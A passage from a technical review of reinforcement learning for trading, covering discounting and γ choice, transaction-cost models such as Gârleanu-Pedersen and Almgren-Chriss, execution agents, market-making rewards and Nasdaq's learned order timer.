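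1/(1 + k·t)

where k is a positive number. This weight falls quickly at first and slowly later, which can make an agent change its mind. Take k = 0.05 and the earlier choice between 1 now and 1.5 in 20 steps. The later trade is worth 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the agent takes the 1. If both trades are 100 steps further away, they are worth 1/6 ≈ 0.17 and 1.5/7 ≈ 0.21, so the agent plans to wait. When the 100 steps have passed, it takes the 1 after all.

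Ordinary discounting avoids such reversals because the comparison depends only on the 20-step gap between the trades. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with proving in 1955 that no other discount function based only on delay avoids them. A hyperbolic trading agent has the same problem as the mean-variance investor who plans to vary the size of their bets and then abandons the plan. It might buy a slow investment and sell it before it pays off, paying trading costs both times.

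Hyperbolic weights can still be reasonable for an agent that doesn't know how risky its situation is. If the chance of trading ending at each step is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution, its probability of surviving t steps is exactly the hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + k·t). A trader who doesn't know how long a profitable pattern will last is in a similar position. But surviving 100 steps is evidence that the risk is low, and an agent that updates its beliefs accordingly becomes more patient and keeps to its plan. The reversal occurs only if the agent restarts from the original weights at every step.

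Standard Q-learning can't use hyperbolic weights directly because the Bellman equation assumes a constant γ. Fedus and colleagues instead train one network to estimate values for many γ at once, then combine the estimates. For example, averaging γᵗ evenly over all γ between 0 and 1 gives 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight for k = 1. The researchers also found that learning values for several horizons together often improved play on Atari video games, whether or not the agent discounted hyperbolically. Trading agents might benefit too, but the experiments did not include markets.

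### Trading experiments that vary γ

Controlled evidence about γ in trading is limited. Designers usually tune it together with many other settings and report results only for the final system. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) searched values between 0.9 and 0.99, and Neagu and colleagues chose between 0.95 and 0.99. Neither range includes 0, so these searches can't show whether looking ahead helps at all.

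In some experiments, γ could hardly have affected which policy was best. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) compared values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 and found that none was clearly best. He suggests that 200 days of trading may have been too short for γ to matter. A simpler explanation is that the prices followed a simulated random walk, on which every policy has an expected profit of zero.

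*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023) tested γ from 0.95 to 0.999 on agents that hedge, which means trading to offset the risk of another position. One agent used DDPG, the policy-gradient algorithm, and the other learned from whole simulated price paths. As γ approached 1, the DDPG agent's results changed noticeably, while the other agent's results stayed within their usual variation. Trading was free and the agents earned a reward for each step's hedging result, so the best hedge shouldn't depend on γ. The DDPG agent was therefore probably sensitive to γ because of the way it learned.

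Cornalba and colleagues tested γ on real prices. They gave their Q-learning network γ as an extra input and drew a new value at random at every training step. A designer could then wait until after training to choose how much weight the agent gives later returns. The data included hourly cryptocurrency prices, daily prices of Apple and an S&P 500 fund, and minute-by-minute values of an Indian index.

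Agents trained with random γ earned less on the training data than agents with a fixed γ, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the evaluation data. Cornalba and colleagues suspect that the random values discouraged overfitting, and they call for more tests. The comparison can't show which γ is best, because it tested a fixed value against a mix of random ones. It also left out trading fees, which are the main reason for such an agent to look ahead. When the researchers added fees in other experiments, every version of the algorithm they used performed poorly.

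Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, charged their agent a cost of 0.1% of each trade. They report that the best γ was "neither too small nor too large" but give no figures. They also say that a high γ prevents excessive trading and that a low γ makes the agent trade less. These can both be true, because an agent with a low γ won't pay a fee for a small gain that builds up over weeks, but it may trade for a one-day gain without considering the cost of switching back.

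A better experiment would vary only γ, use real prices and realistic costs, and test each agent on data from after its training period. It would also need to score every agent by the same undiscounted measure, such as profit after costs. An agent that earns 1 a day has a cumulative discounted reward of about 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so comparing agents by their own objectives would favour the higher γ even if they traded identically.

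### Changing γ during training

An algorithm can also adjust γ as it learns. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) raised γ gradually, so that the agent learned about the near future first. On the Atari game Q-bert, the average score over five runs rose from 7,960 with a fixed γ of 0.99 to 13,031. On Breakout there was almost no difference. On Seaquest the average improved, but only because two of the five runs did very well.

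Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm set γ itself, and in some experiments λ as well. It adjusts them to improve a separate score that has its own fixed γ. Without that fixed γ, the algorithm might change its objective to one that is easy to satisfy instead of one that its designer wants.

*AdaGamma* (2026) learns a different γ for each state. Learning these values without further constraints led to degenerate behaviour, so AdaGamma adds a consistency requirement. The method had positive results in a four-week trial at the delivery company JD Logistics. A trading agent could use the same idea to look less far ahead when markets are volatile, but γ would then reflect how predictable prices are rather than how patient the investor is.

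## Transaction costs and trading on forecasts of different lengths

An agent pays a transaction cost when it buys and has to earn that cost back while it holds the position. Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends on how long the forecast lasts as well as how large a return it predicts.

### Two signals with the same forecast for tomorrow

Suppose two signals each forecast that a share will rise by 0.10% tomorrow. Buying the share and later selling it costs 0.30% in total, half at each end. The first signal has a half-life of one day, so the forecast rise halves with each further day. The second has a half-life of 20 days. An agent that buys and holds until the forecast has faded can expect to gain, before costs:

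fast signal: 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.20%

slow signal: 0.10 / (1 − 2^(−1/20)) ≈ 2.9%

A myopic agent trades on neither signal, because the 0.10% return expected tomorrow doesn't even cover the 0.15% cost of buying. A patient agent trades only on the slow signal, expecting to recover the full cost on the fourth day and earn about 2.6% overall. Trading on the fast signal would lose 0.10% after costs.

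The fast trade loses money at any discount factor γ, but the slow trade can be worthwhile even if the agent discounts future returns fairly heavily. If the agent counts the whole cost at the start, the slow trade is worth 0.10/(1 − 0.966γ) − 0.30, which is positive when γ exceeds about 0.69, an effective horizon of just over three days.

A designer could try to fix the myopic agent by spreading the cost over several days, which *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (Boyd, Busseti and colleagues, 2017) compares to amortisation. Spread over 20 days, the cost is only 0.015% a day, so the agent trades on the slow signal. But it also trades on the fast one, and loses money. The agent treats the two signals alike however the cost is spread, because their forecasts for tomorrow are identical.

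A fast signal that is too weak to justify a trade can still help with timing. Suppose the slow signal forecasts a rise of 0.10% tomorrow and the fast signal forecasts a fall of 0.20%. The combined forecasts for the next three days are about −0.10%, 0% and +0.04%. An agent that doesn't own the share should wait for the fall to pass and then buy. An agent that already owns it should do nothing, because selling and buying back would cost 0.30% to avoid a loss of 0.10%.

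### The Gârleanu-Pedersen model

*Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) gives an exact solution for an agent with many assets and many signals. The one-asset version shows how it works.

Let xₜ be the number of shares the agent holds after trading on day t, and ΔPₜ₊₁ the next price change, less interest. Several signals forecast this change. Signal i contributes mᵢ dollars to the forecast and loses a fraction φᵢ of its size each day on average. A signal with a one-day half-life has φ = 0.5, and one with a 20-day half-life has φ ≈ 0.034.

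The agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ { γᵗ⁺¹·[ xₜ·ΔPₜ₊₁ − (κ/2)·v·xₜ² ] − γᵗ·(c/2)·v·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)² }

The square brackets contain the next day's profit and a quadratic penalty for risk, where v is the variance of the price change. The last term is the trading cost, and c sets its level. The trading cost has one fewer factor of γ because the agent pays it today and earns the profit tomorrow.

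The cost grows with the square of the trade's size, as it would if each order moved the price in proportion to its size. The cost also grows with v, because a dealer who takes the other side of the trade wants compensation for the risk of holding the shares.

If trading were free, the agent would move every day to the position

targetₜ = (m₁ + m₂ + …) / (κ·v)

This is the same rule as for the quadratic reward without costs. With costs, the agent moves only part of the way, and towards a different position:

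xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + τ·(aimₜ − xₜ₋₁)

aimₜ = z·targetₜ + (1 − z)·E[aimₜ₊₁]

The fraction τ is the trading rate. The second line defines the aim as an average of today's target and all expected future targets, with weights z, z(1 − z), z(1 − z)² and so on. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen compare this to a hunter who aims ahead of a flying duck.

Both fractions depend on a number a, which measures how much it matters to start the day in the wrong position. Starting d shares away from the aim lowers the agent's expected future value by (a/2)·v·d². Putting this into the Bellman equation gives a quadratic equation for a, with the solution

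a = ½·[ −b + √(b² + 4κc) ], where b = κ + c·(1 − γ)/γ

Then τ = a/c and z = κ/(κ + a). The aim also has a direct formula, in which each signal shrinks according to how fast it fades:

aimₜ = [ m₁/(1 + φ₁·a/κ) + m₂/(1 + φ₂·a/κ) + … ] / (κ·v)

### How patience, cost and risk aversion change the rule

The table applies these formulas to the one-day and 20-day signals, with c equal to 100 times κ. The last two columns give the share of each signal that remains in the aim.

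| γ | Share of the gap closed each day | Weight of today's target | Fast signal kept | Slow signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 50% | 67% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 15% | 26% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 10% | 18% | 76% |
| 0.999 | 9.5% | 10% | 17% | 76% |

A more patient agent trades faster. It pays the trading cost today, and because it values later profits more, it is willing to pay more to reach a good position soon. It also aims further ahead, which reduces the weight on the fast signal much more than on the slow one. The rule hardly changes beyond γ = 0.99 because both signals have mostly faded within 100 days.

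A higher cost slows trading and further increases the slow signal's relative weight. At γ = 0.99, quadrupling c reduces the trading rate from 9.0% to 4.4%, and the slow signal's weight rises from 4.2 to 6.1 times the fast signal's. Higher risk aversion makes the target smaller, but the agent moves towards it faster because holding the wrong position is penalised more heavily. The variance v affects the size of the target but not the trading rate, because it raises the risk penalty and the cost in the same proportion.

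An agent that considers only one period closes a fraction κ/(κ + c) of the gap to today's target. Suppose each signal alone sets a target of 100 shares and the agent starts with none. The one-period agent buys about one share on either signal. With γ = 0.99, the forward-looking agent buys 6.9 shares on the slow signal and 1.6 on the fast one. Lowering the one-period agent's c makes it trade faster, but Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen show that no choice of c and κ gives the right balance between signals that fade at different speeds.

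The forward-looking agent buys a little on the fast signal, whereas the patient agent in the earlier example ignored it, because the two face different forms of trading cost. When the cost is quadratic, a very small trade costs almost nothing, so the agent trades every day. When the cost is a fixed percentage, the best policy is to leave the position unchanged until it is far enough from the ideal one.

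### A test on commodity futures

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen tested their rule on 15 commodity futures, including crude oil, gold and coffee, from 1996 to January 2009. They forecast daily price changes from returns over the past five days, one year and five years. These signals had half-lives of 2.4, 206 and 700 days. Gains over the two shorter periods predicted further gains, while gains over five years predicted losses. They used a discount rate of 2% a year (γ ≈ 0.9999 per day) and set κ to suit an investor with about $1 billion.

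The study bases its trading cost on an estimate that buying or selling 1.59% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.10%. It also tests a cost twice as high. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | After costs | After doubled costs |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the target every day | −9.84 | −10.11 |
| Best one-period rule | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Forward-looking rule | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Before costs, moving to the target every day had the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.83, compared with 0.62 for the forward-looking rule. The result for the one-period rule is the best of ten trading speeds. At high speeds, the one-period rule spent too much trading on the five-day signal, and at low speeds it missed much of the profit from the other signals.

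The researchers estimated the forecasts from the same years they tested on, so the test shows the value of planning rather than the profit an investor could have made. They also warn that the five-day signal is fragile and changes sign in some versions of the analysis. The forward-looking rule's advantage comes mainly from giving this signal less weight.

### Planning several days ahead without learning

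An agent can look ahead without reinforcement learning if it has forecasts for several days. Boyd and colleagues describe a method in which a program plans trades for the next H days to maximise forecast profit minus risk and costs. It carries out only the first trade and makes a new plan the next day. The plan includes the later trades only to keep today's trade from leaving the portfolio in a bad position. The designer can also require the plan to end in cash, so that it includes the cost of selling whatever it buys.

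This method treats its forecasts as certain, although new information will arrive before the later trades. That doesn't matter in the Gârleanu-Pedersen model, because the optimal rule doesn't depend on how much the signals vary at random. A planner with a long enough horizon would therefore make the optimal trades. With other kinds of cost the method is only approximate, but Boyd and colleagues cite earlier numerical work in which the loss was very small. They also note that the supposedly optimal solution relies on assumptions about returns that may be wrong.

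The researchers' own comparison used S&P 500 stocks from 2012 to 2016 and a starting portfolio of $100 million. They made artificial forecasts by adding noise to the actual returns, so that the forecast direction was correct about 54% of the time. Planning two days ahead gave substantially higher returns for the same risk than planning one day ahead. However, the two-day planner also received a forecast for the second day, and they attribute most of its advantage to this extra information.

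The one-day planner did best when it treated trading costs as about six times their true size, whereas amortising them would have made them count for less. The higher figure probably helped because each forecast covered only a single day, so a position had little time to earn back its cost.

### Learned agents against a known optimum

A simulated market that follows the Gârleanu-Pedersen model has a known optimal policy, which makes it a useful test for reinforcement learning. Brini and Tantari (2021) trained three kinds of agent to trade one asset in such a market, using Q-learning with a table, Q-learning with a neural network (a deep Q-network, or DQN), and PPO. The agents received only the latest return and their own holdings as inputs, while the optimal policy used the signals themselves.

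About halfway through training, DQN came close to the optimal profit after costs. PPO also came close, but its results varied more between runs. The table-based agents barely reached half the optimal profit, and with two signals, many of them never traded.

These results show that an agent can learn when a trade is worth its cost, but the conditions were favorable. DQN trained on 300,000 steps, equivalent to about 1,200 years of daily prices. The researchers also based the agents' range of trade sizes on the optimal rule's trades.

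The two signals had half-lives of 170 and 350 days, so the test didn't include the harder choice between a signal that lasts a day and one that lasts a month. Brini and Tantari say that DQN can handle signals of different speeds unless one is very noisy and has a half-life under ten days. The five-day commodity signal had a half-life of 2.4 days, which is below that limit.

They then changed the market so that the known rule was no longer optimal. With more frequent extreme price changes, DQN and PPO matched or beat the rule. When calm and volatile periods alternated, both earned more than the rule after costs, partly because they held smaller positions. But when the market had both volatile periods and extreme price changes, DQN's Sharpe ratio was lower than the rule's. A learned agent may therefore be most useful when the designer's model of the market is wrong, though in this test the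 agents could train in the changed market for as long as they needed.

In *A Deep Neural Network Algorithm for Linear-Quadratic Portfolio Optimization with MGARCH*, Papanicolaou, Fu and colleagues (2023) compared a learned policy with a one-period optimiser. Their agent had to invest a large sum of new money in 11 American sector funds. Trading costs were quadratic and rose when the funds moved together more closely. The agent started from the one-period formula, and a neural network learned a correction for future effects.

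On simulated prices, $100 grew to $107.91 with the learned policy and $105.96 with the one-period optimiser, averaged over ten sets of tests. On real prices, the learned policy gained an average of 1.66% a year and the optimiser 1.55%, with the learned policy doing better in four of the five test periods. The researchers had raised the trading cost in the test on real prices to make the difference easier to see, but the gap was still smaller than on simulated prices. They suggest that the real market may not have followed the model they used for training.

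The learned policy invested the money faster than the one-period optimiser, as the Gârleanu-Pedersen formulas predict for a patient agent. The forecasts of average returns in this task didn't fade, so the policy had no fast-fading and slow-fading signals to balance. A one-period optimiser with a lower cost setting might have closed much of the gap.

### Agents under different cost models

A simple way to test an agent is to raise its trading costs and measure how much of its return remains. *Foresee to Trade* (2026) raised the cost of each purchase or sale from 0.01% to 0.50%. The agent kept more than 95% of its return in four of five portfolios and 84.9% in the other, which suggests that it traded little. But an agent can pass such a test and still not be worth using. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026), a PPO agent gained 188% at a cost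 of 0.05% and 141% at 2%, while buying and holding the same stocks gained 244%.

Low turnover doesn't show that an agent has learned to weigh costs. When Huang and colleagues deducted costs after the fact, their agent's lead over PPO and DDPG widened because it traded less. Sood and colleagues report that their agent, which was trained without costs, had lower turnover than mean-variance optimisation.

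*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) describes an agent whose reward includes penalties for trading costs and for moving with the market. The agent had higher Sharpe ratios than one-step optimisation methods on seven stock indices. The paper attributes this more to the reward than to the learning algorithm, because the same settings worked in every market. That is weak evidence, since it doesn't show how the agent would do with a different reward.

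Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, varied the form of the cost. They trained agents on stocks in the NASDAQ 100, an index of large companies, using data from 2010 onwards, and kept 2025 for the final test. One cost model charged a flat 0.10% of every trade. The other, based on the work of Almgren and Chriss, charged

0.05% + k·σ·(order size / average daily volume)

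per dollar traded, where σ is daily volatility and k combines the temporary and permanent effects on the price. The permanent effect also carried over to later trades, with a half-life of five days.

Small orders cost less under the second model than under the flat fee, and large orders cost more. If k is 1 and σ is 2%, an order for 0.2% of the daily volume costs about 0.054% under the second model, roughly half the flat fee, and the two models give the same cost at 2.5% of the volume.

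The researchers trained agents with PPO, DDPG, advantage actor-critic (A2C), soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3) in three settings. In the first, the agents bought and sold individual stocks and learned from a differential Sharpe reward with a drawdown penalty. In the second, they could also borrow and sell short. In the third, they chose portfolio weights and learned from log returns. The table shows total test returns in the third setting, after automated tuning.

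| Algorithm | Flat fee | Market impact |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 26% | 32% |
| PPO | 31% | 28% |
| A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
| SAC | 30% | 29% |
| DDPG | 28% | 27% |

In the first setting, PPO's return fell from 34% to 25% under the impact model, while TD3's rose from 24% to 30%, moving it from worst to best among the agents. An equal-weighted fund of the same index gained 19%. With borrowing and short selling, where the agents weren't tuned, all of them did worse than the fund.

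Abbade and Costa conclude that the cost model changes which algorithm looks best. The rankings are uncertain, though, because each combination was backtested only once, and a Sharpe ratio estimated from a single year has a standard error of about 1. Even two identical agents could easily differ by several percentage points.

The changes in trading behaviour are larger. An untuned TD3 agent replaced 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat fee and spent $200,000 a day on costs. Under the impact model, it replaced 1% a day and spent $8,000, while its total return fell only from 22% to 18%. The tuned PPO agent's costs fell by 55%, although its turnover fell only from 1.3% to 1.1% a day. Its average order was below 0.2% of daily volume, so much of that saving probably came from the lower charge on small orders.

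Some agents also traded more the longer they trained. During training under the impact model, an untuned PPO agent's daily turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9%, and a tuned one's rose from 0.5% to 1.5%. This may be because the agents were fitting ever smaller movements in past prices, which seemed to justify the cost of trading on them.

The experiment tested each agent under the same cost model used to train it, so the results don't show how much an agent trained with a flat fee would lose in a market where its orders move prices. For a designer who has trained such an agent, that is the most important comparison.

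## Executing large orders and making markets

When a pension fund sells a million shares, someone has to decide how quickly to sell them. This task is called execution, and brokers usually give it to software that splits the order into smaller trades. Selling fast pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to price changes. Market makers face a related problem. They earn the spread by buying from sellers and selling to buyers, but in between they hold inventory that can lose value.

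### The Almgren-Chriss schedule

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, set out the standard model of execution. A seller has X shares and must sell them all by time T. The cost of doing so, called the implementation shortfall, is the value of the shares at the arrival price (the market price when the order arrives) minus the cash the seller receives. The seller chooses the schedule that minimises

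E + κ·V

where E is the expected shortfall and V is its variance. This formula has no factor of one half, so a given κ penalises risk twice as heavily as in the earlier mean-variance objective.

Apart from the seller's own impact, the price follows a random walk with a daily standard deviation of σ. The permanent impact costs almost the same under every schedule, so the seller mainly has to balance temporary impact against price risk. The best schedule leaves the seller at time t with

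x(t) = X · sinh(k·(T − t)) / sinh(k·T), where k ≈ √(κσ²/c)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and c is the temporary fall in price for each share sold per day. A larger κ means selling more at the start. As κ approaches zero, the schedule approaches selling the same amount every day.

In Almgren and Chriss's example, the seller has a million shares worth $50 each and five days to sell them. The price has a daily standard deviation of $0.95, and selling 1% of the market's daily volume temporarily lowers it by 12.5 cents. With one sale a day, their formulas give the following schedules, in thousands of shares:

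| κ | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Expected shortfall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | $0.66 million | $1.04 million |
| 0.000001 | 458 | 252 | 142 | 86 | 62 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |
| 0.000002 | 571 | 246 | 107 | 49 | 28 | $1.14 million | $0.45 million |

The seller with κ = 0.000001 pays about $249,000 more on average than the seller who ignores risk, and reduces the standard deviation by about $437,000. Selling everything on the first day would cost $2.56 million.

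The first reductions in risk add little to the expected shortfall. At κ = 0.0000001, the expected shortfall is only 1% higher than at κ = 0, but the variance is 15% lower. Almgren and Chriss conclude that anyone who dislikes risk at all should sell somewhat faster at the start.

They also prove that a seller who recalculates the schedule partway through will get the rest of the original schedule. The proof compares only schedules fixed in advance. A seller who could commit to an adaptive plan would do slightly better on the same objective by selling faster after the price rises, just as a bettor who commits to a plan for the repeated bet stakes less after a win.

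### From a schedule to a learned agent

Almgren and Chriss estimated how much a seller could gain by reacting to correlations between successive price changes. For the stock in their example, the gain is about $19 a day if the correlation between ten-minute price changes is −0.1, and about $257 if it is −0.5. The gain doesn't grow with the size of the order, so it is negligible next to a shortfall of several hundred thousand dollars.

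A learned agent can still help because the model treats each sale as a single trade at a price given by a formula, while a real exchange has an order book, a list of all current offers to buy and sell. A seller can use a market order, which trades immediately at the best prices available, or a limit order, which sets a minimum price and waits for a buyer. An agent can learn when to wait with a limit order and when to accept a worse price with a market order.

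In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006), Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns trained the first reinforcement learning agents for trade execution on a large set of real order-book data. The agents had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares of Amazon, Qualcomm or Nvidia within two or eight minutes. The simplest agents received only the time and number of shares remaining as inputs. At each decision, an agent chose the price of a limit order for all its remaining shares. When time ran out, the simulator traded any shares left at whatever prices were available.

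The reward was the cash from each sale, measured against the mid-price at the start. The training program worked backwards from the deadline. It first calculated the cost of having to trade the remaining shares at the end, then used that cost to find the best price one step earlier, and so on. It assumed that the agent's orders didn't affect the later order book, so it could try every possible inventory at every moment in the data.

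The researchers trained on a year of data and tested on another six months, this time including the effect of the agent's orders on the book. They compared the agents with the best strategy of placing one limit order and leaving it until the deadline. Knowing only the time and shares left, the agents reduced trading costs by 27% to 36%. They asked for higher prices when they had plenty of time, and accepted worse prices when they had many shares left and little time.

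Costs fell by a further 13% on average when the state also included the spread, the cost of an immediate market order and recent trading volume. Nevmyvaka and colleagues report a total improvement of 50% or more, although their average figures combine to between 37% and 44%. The imbalance between buyers' and sellers' offered volumes predicted future costs, but adding it to the state reduced costs by only 0.13%, because the best price to choose was the same whatever the imbalance.

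The simulation could not show how other traders would have reacted to the agents' orders. The baseline was a strategy that never changes its order, so the comparison also doesn't show how much the agents would gain over a good schedule.

### Rewards for execution

Most execution agents still learn from some form of shortfall. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) rewards an agent at each step with

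(cash received − shares sold × initial buying price) / size of the order

Over the whole order, these rewards add up to the average revenue per share relative to the initial price. Dividing the rewards by the order size made training faster.

Expected shortfall does not penalise risk. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) treats minimising it as equivalent to finding the best balance between market impact and price risk, but this is true only if waiting is costly on average, for example because the price tends to move against the trader. If the price follows a random walk, expected shortfall is the objective with κ = 0, and a patient agent has no incentive to avoid the risk of a large loss.

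*TT-DAC-PS* (2026) describes another common reward, based on the Almgren-Chriss measure, which is the expected cost of selling the remaining shares plus κ times the risk. If this measure depends only on the state, its changes can safely be added to a reward as a shaping term when γ = 1. But they can't be the whole reward, because they add up to the same total however the sale is completed.

The designer also has to make sure the agent finishes the order. A simulator can force a final trade, as Nevmyvaka and colleagues did, or the reward can include a penalty for unfinished orders, as in *ABIDES-MARL*. If the penalty is too small, the agent does better by leaving the order unfinished. This happens, for example, when buying the last shares costs 50 cents a share more than the arrival price and the penalty is 30 cents a share.

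*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, argues that an agent with a better average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk. It recommends hard controls on completion and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. It also recommends comparing the agent with a schedule that has the same order and the same information, rather than judging it by the portfolio's profit, which depends on the original decision to trade.

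### Avellaneda and Stoikov's reservation price

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, give market makers a rule for setting prices. A market maker who holds q shares at time t should centre its quotes on the reservation price:

reservation price = s − q·κ·σ²·(T − t)

where s is the mid-price and T is the end of trading. At this price, the market maker is indifferent between holding its current inventory and trading one share more or less. If it already holds shares, its reservation price is below the mid-price. It then offers to sell more cheaply and to buy at a lower price, so other traders are more likely to reduce its inventory than add to it.

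The best spread around this price is approximately

κσ²·(T − t) + (2/κ)·ln(1 + κ/d)

where d measures how quickly orders become rarer as the market maker moves its quotes away from the mid-price. In their example, s = $100, σ = $2, κ = 0.1, T = 1 and d = 1.5. With no inventory at the start, the market maker offers to buy at $99.15 and sell at $100.85. If it holds two shares, both prices fall by 80 cents, to $98.35 and $100.05.

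The adjustment shrinks to zero as the end approaches, because less time remains for the price to move. This assumes that the market maker can value its final inventory at the mid-price, but in practice selling that inventory would cost money.

Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this rule with quotes that had the same average spread but stayed centred on the mid-price. They ran 1,000 simulations for each κ. The table shows average profit, with the standard deviation in brackets.

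| κ | Adjusted for inventory | Centred on the mid-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) |
| 0.1 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) |
| 1 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) |

At κ = 0.1, the market maker gives up 5% of its profit and nearly halves the standard deviation. Raising κ from 0.1 to 1 halves its profit, largely because the wider spread discourages other traders, but reduces the standard deviation only from 6.6 to 5.0.

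### A reward that discounts speculative gains

The formulas depend on a model of how orders arrive. A learning agent can instead find its prices from market data, but if its reward is plain profit, it may speculate with its inventory rather than earn the spread. Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by changing how the reward treats gains on inventory:

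reward = spread earnings + I·Δm − max(0, η·I·Δm)

Here I is the inventory, Δm is the change in the mid-price, and η is a damping factor between 0 and 1. Spread earnings measure how much the agent's trade prices beat the mid-price. With η = 0.6, a $10 gain on inventory counts as $4, while a $10 loss counts in full.

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, holding inventory has an expected profit of zero but a negative expected reward:

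−(η/2) · |I| · |Δm|

The damping therefore acts like a penalty on inventory that grows with the size of the position and with volatility. An agent can still speculate, but it needs a better forecast. If upward and downward moves are equally large, holding shares adds to the expected reward only when the probability of a rise exceeds 1/(2 − η), which is 71% at η = 0.6.

Damping gains and losses equally would not have this effect, because a favourable forecast would still produce a positive, though smaller, expected reward. Spooner and colleagues tested this symmetric version and found that it made the agent's problems worse.

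The simulator used data on ten European stocks from January to August 2010. Whenever the order book changed, the agent chose either one of nine pairs of buying and selling prices or a market order to reduce its inventory. Its discount factor of γ = 0.97 gave it an effective horizon of only about 33 order book changes.

The table compares the plain and dampened rewards on four of the stocks, with η = 0.6. Profits are daily averages divided by the average market spread, in units of 10,000, with standard deviations in brackets.

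| Stock | Plain profit reward | Dampened reward |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 (155.3) | 13.9 (10.6) |
| Vodafone | 6.7 (37.3) | 9.6 (6.9) |
| ING | −11.0 (343.3) | −6.7 (68.8) |
| Santander | 39.6 (255.7) | 5.8 (13.2) |

Average profit rose on five of the ten stocks and fell on the other five, but the standard deviation fell on all ten, by 64% to 97%. Some of the drops in average profit may be due to chance, because the tests covered only 40 days. The plain agent's average of 39.6 on Santander, for example, has a standard error of about 40.

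In tests on HSBC, the agent also went from holding large, one-sided inventories to small ones centred on zero once η reached about 0.1. Training became more stable too.

Spooner and colleagues then combined the dampened reward with a better representation of the market. Their agent held between 1 and 229 shares on average, depending on the stock, compared with 205 to 3,021 for a market maker that quoted at a fixed distance from the mid-price. It earned more than that market maker on seven of the ten stocks but lost money on ING and Nokia. The simulator left out fees and delays, and the agent's orders couldn't affect later prices.

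### Later tests of inventory rewards

Researchers still use the dampened reward, for example in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, but later comparisons are less favourable. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with it earned more than agents rewarded for plain profit but still managed inventory poorly. Agents trained with a reward that directly accounted for inventory earned more at one setting and less at another.

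Sadighian (2020), in *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making*, compared seven reward functions for agents trading Bitcoin. He trained the agents on eight days of data and tested them on 30, using two algorithms, six sets of inputs and two ways of dividing time into steps. Only 38 of the 168 agents made money.

A version of the dampened reward was profitable in 2 of 24 cases. Agents trained on it closed positions too early and missed large price movements, and the results were very sensitive to the damping factor. But this version removed paper gains and counted only 35% of paper losses, so it did not directly test the original formula.

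The agents' other mistakes also matched their rewards. When the reward counted only changes in the value of inventory, it left out fees, so agents traded too often and all 24 lost money. When it counted only realised profit, agents held positions for long periods regardless of their paper gains or losses. Agents did best with a reward that gave a fixed bonus or penalty when a completed trade reached a set profit or loss, making money in 11 of 24 cases. One of these agents gained 17.6%, slightly more than the 16.3% from holding Bitcoin, but luck probably contributed, since this was the best of 168 results.

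A reward that combines several terms can count the same earnings twice. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) adds a dampened version of the agent's total profit to its earnings relative to the mid-price, then penalises the square of its inventory. Total profit already includes those earnings, so a trade that earns $1 from the spread adds $1 to the reward, plus whatever part of that dollar remains after dampening. The double counting may encourage trading, but it also makes the agent willing to accept more inventory risk for each dollar it earns.

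Designers can also change the training market instead of the reward. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes agents trained against an adversary that changes the simulator's settings or moves the agent's quotes. Such training can prepare an agent for conditions that are rare in past data. A separate problem is that several market-making agents in the same market may learn not to compete with each other.

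### Systems in use

The Nasdaq stock exchange uses reinforcement learning to decide how long certain orders must wait. These orders trade at the mid-price, and the wait protects investors from faster traders who take advantage of an imminent price change. A longer wait gives more protection but causes investors to miss more trades. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and reduced it to ten milliseconds in 2020.

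In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a version with a learned timer. Every 30 seconds, the system processes 142 types of data about each stock and either keeps the wait the same or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The wait normally stays between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. If prices become very unstable, a fixed rule overrides the learned policy and raises the wait to 12 milliseconds.

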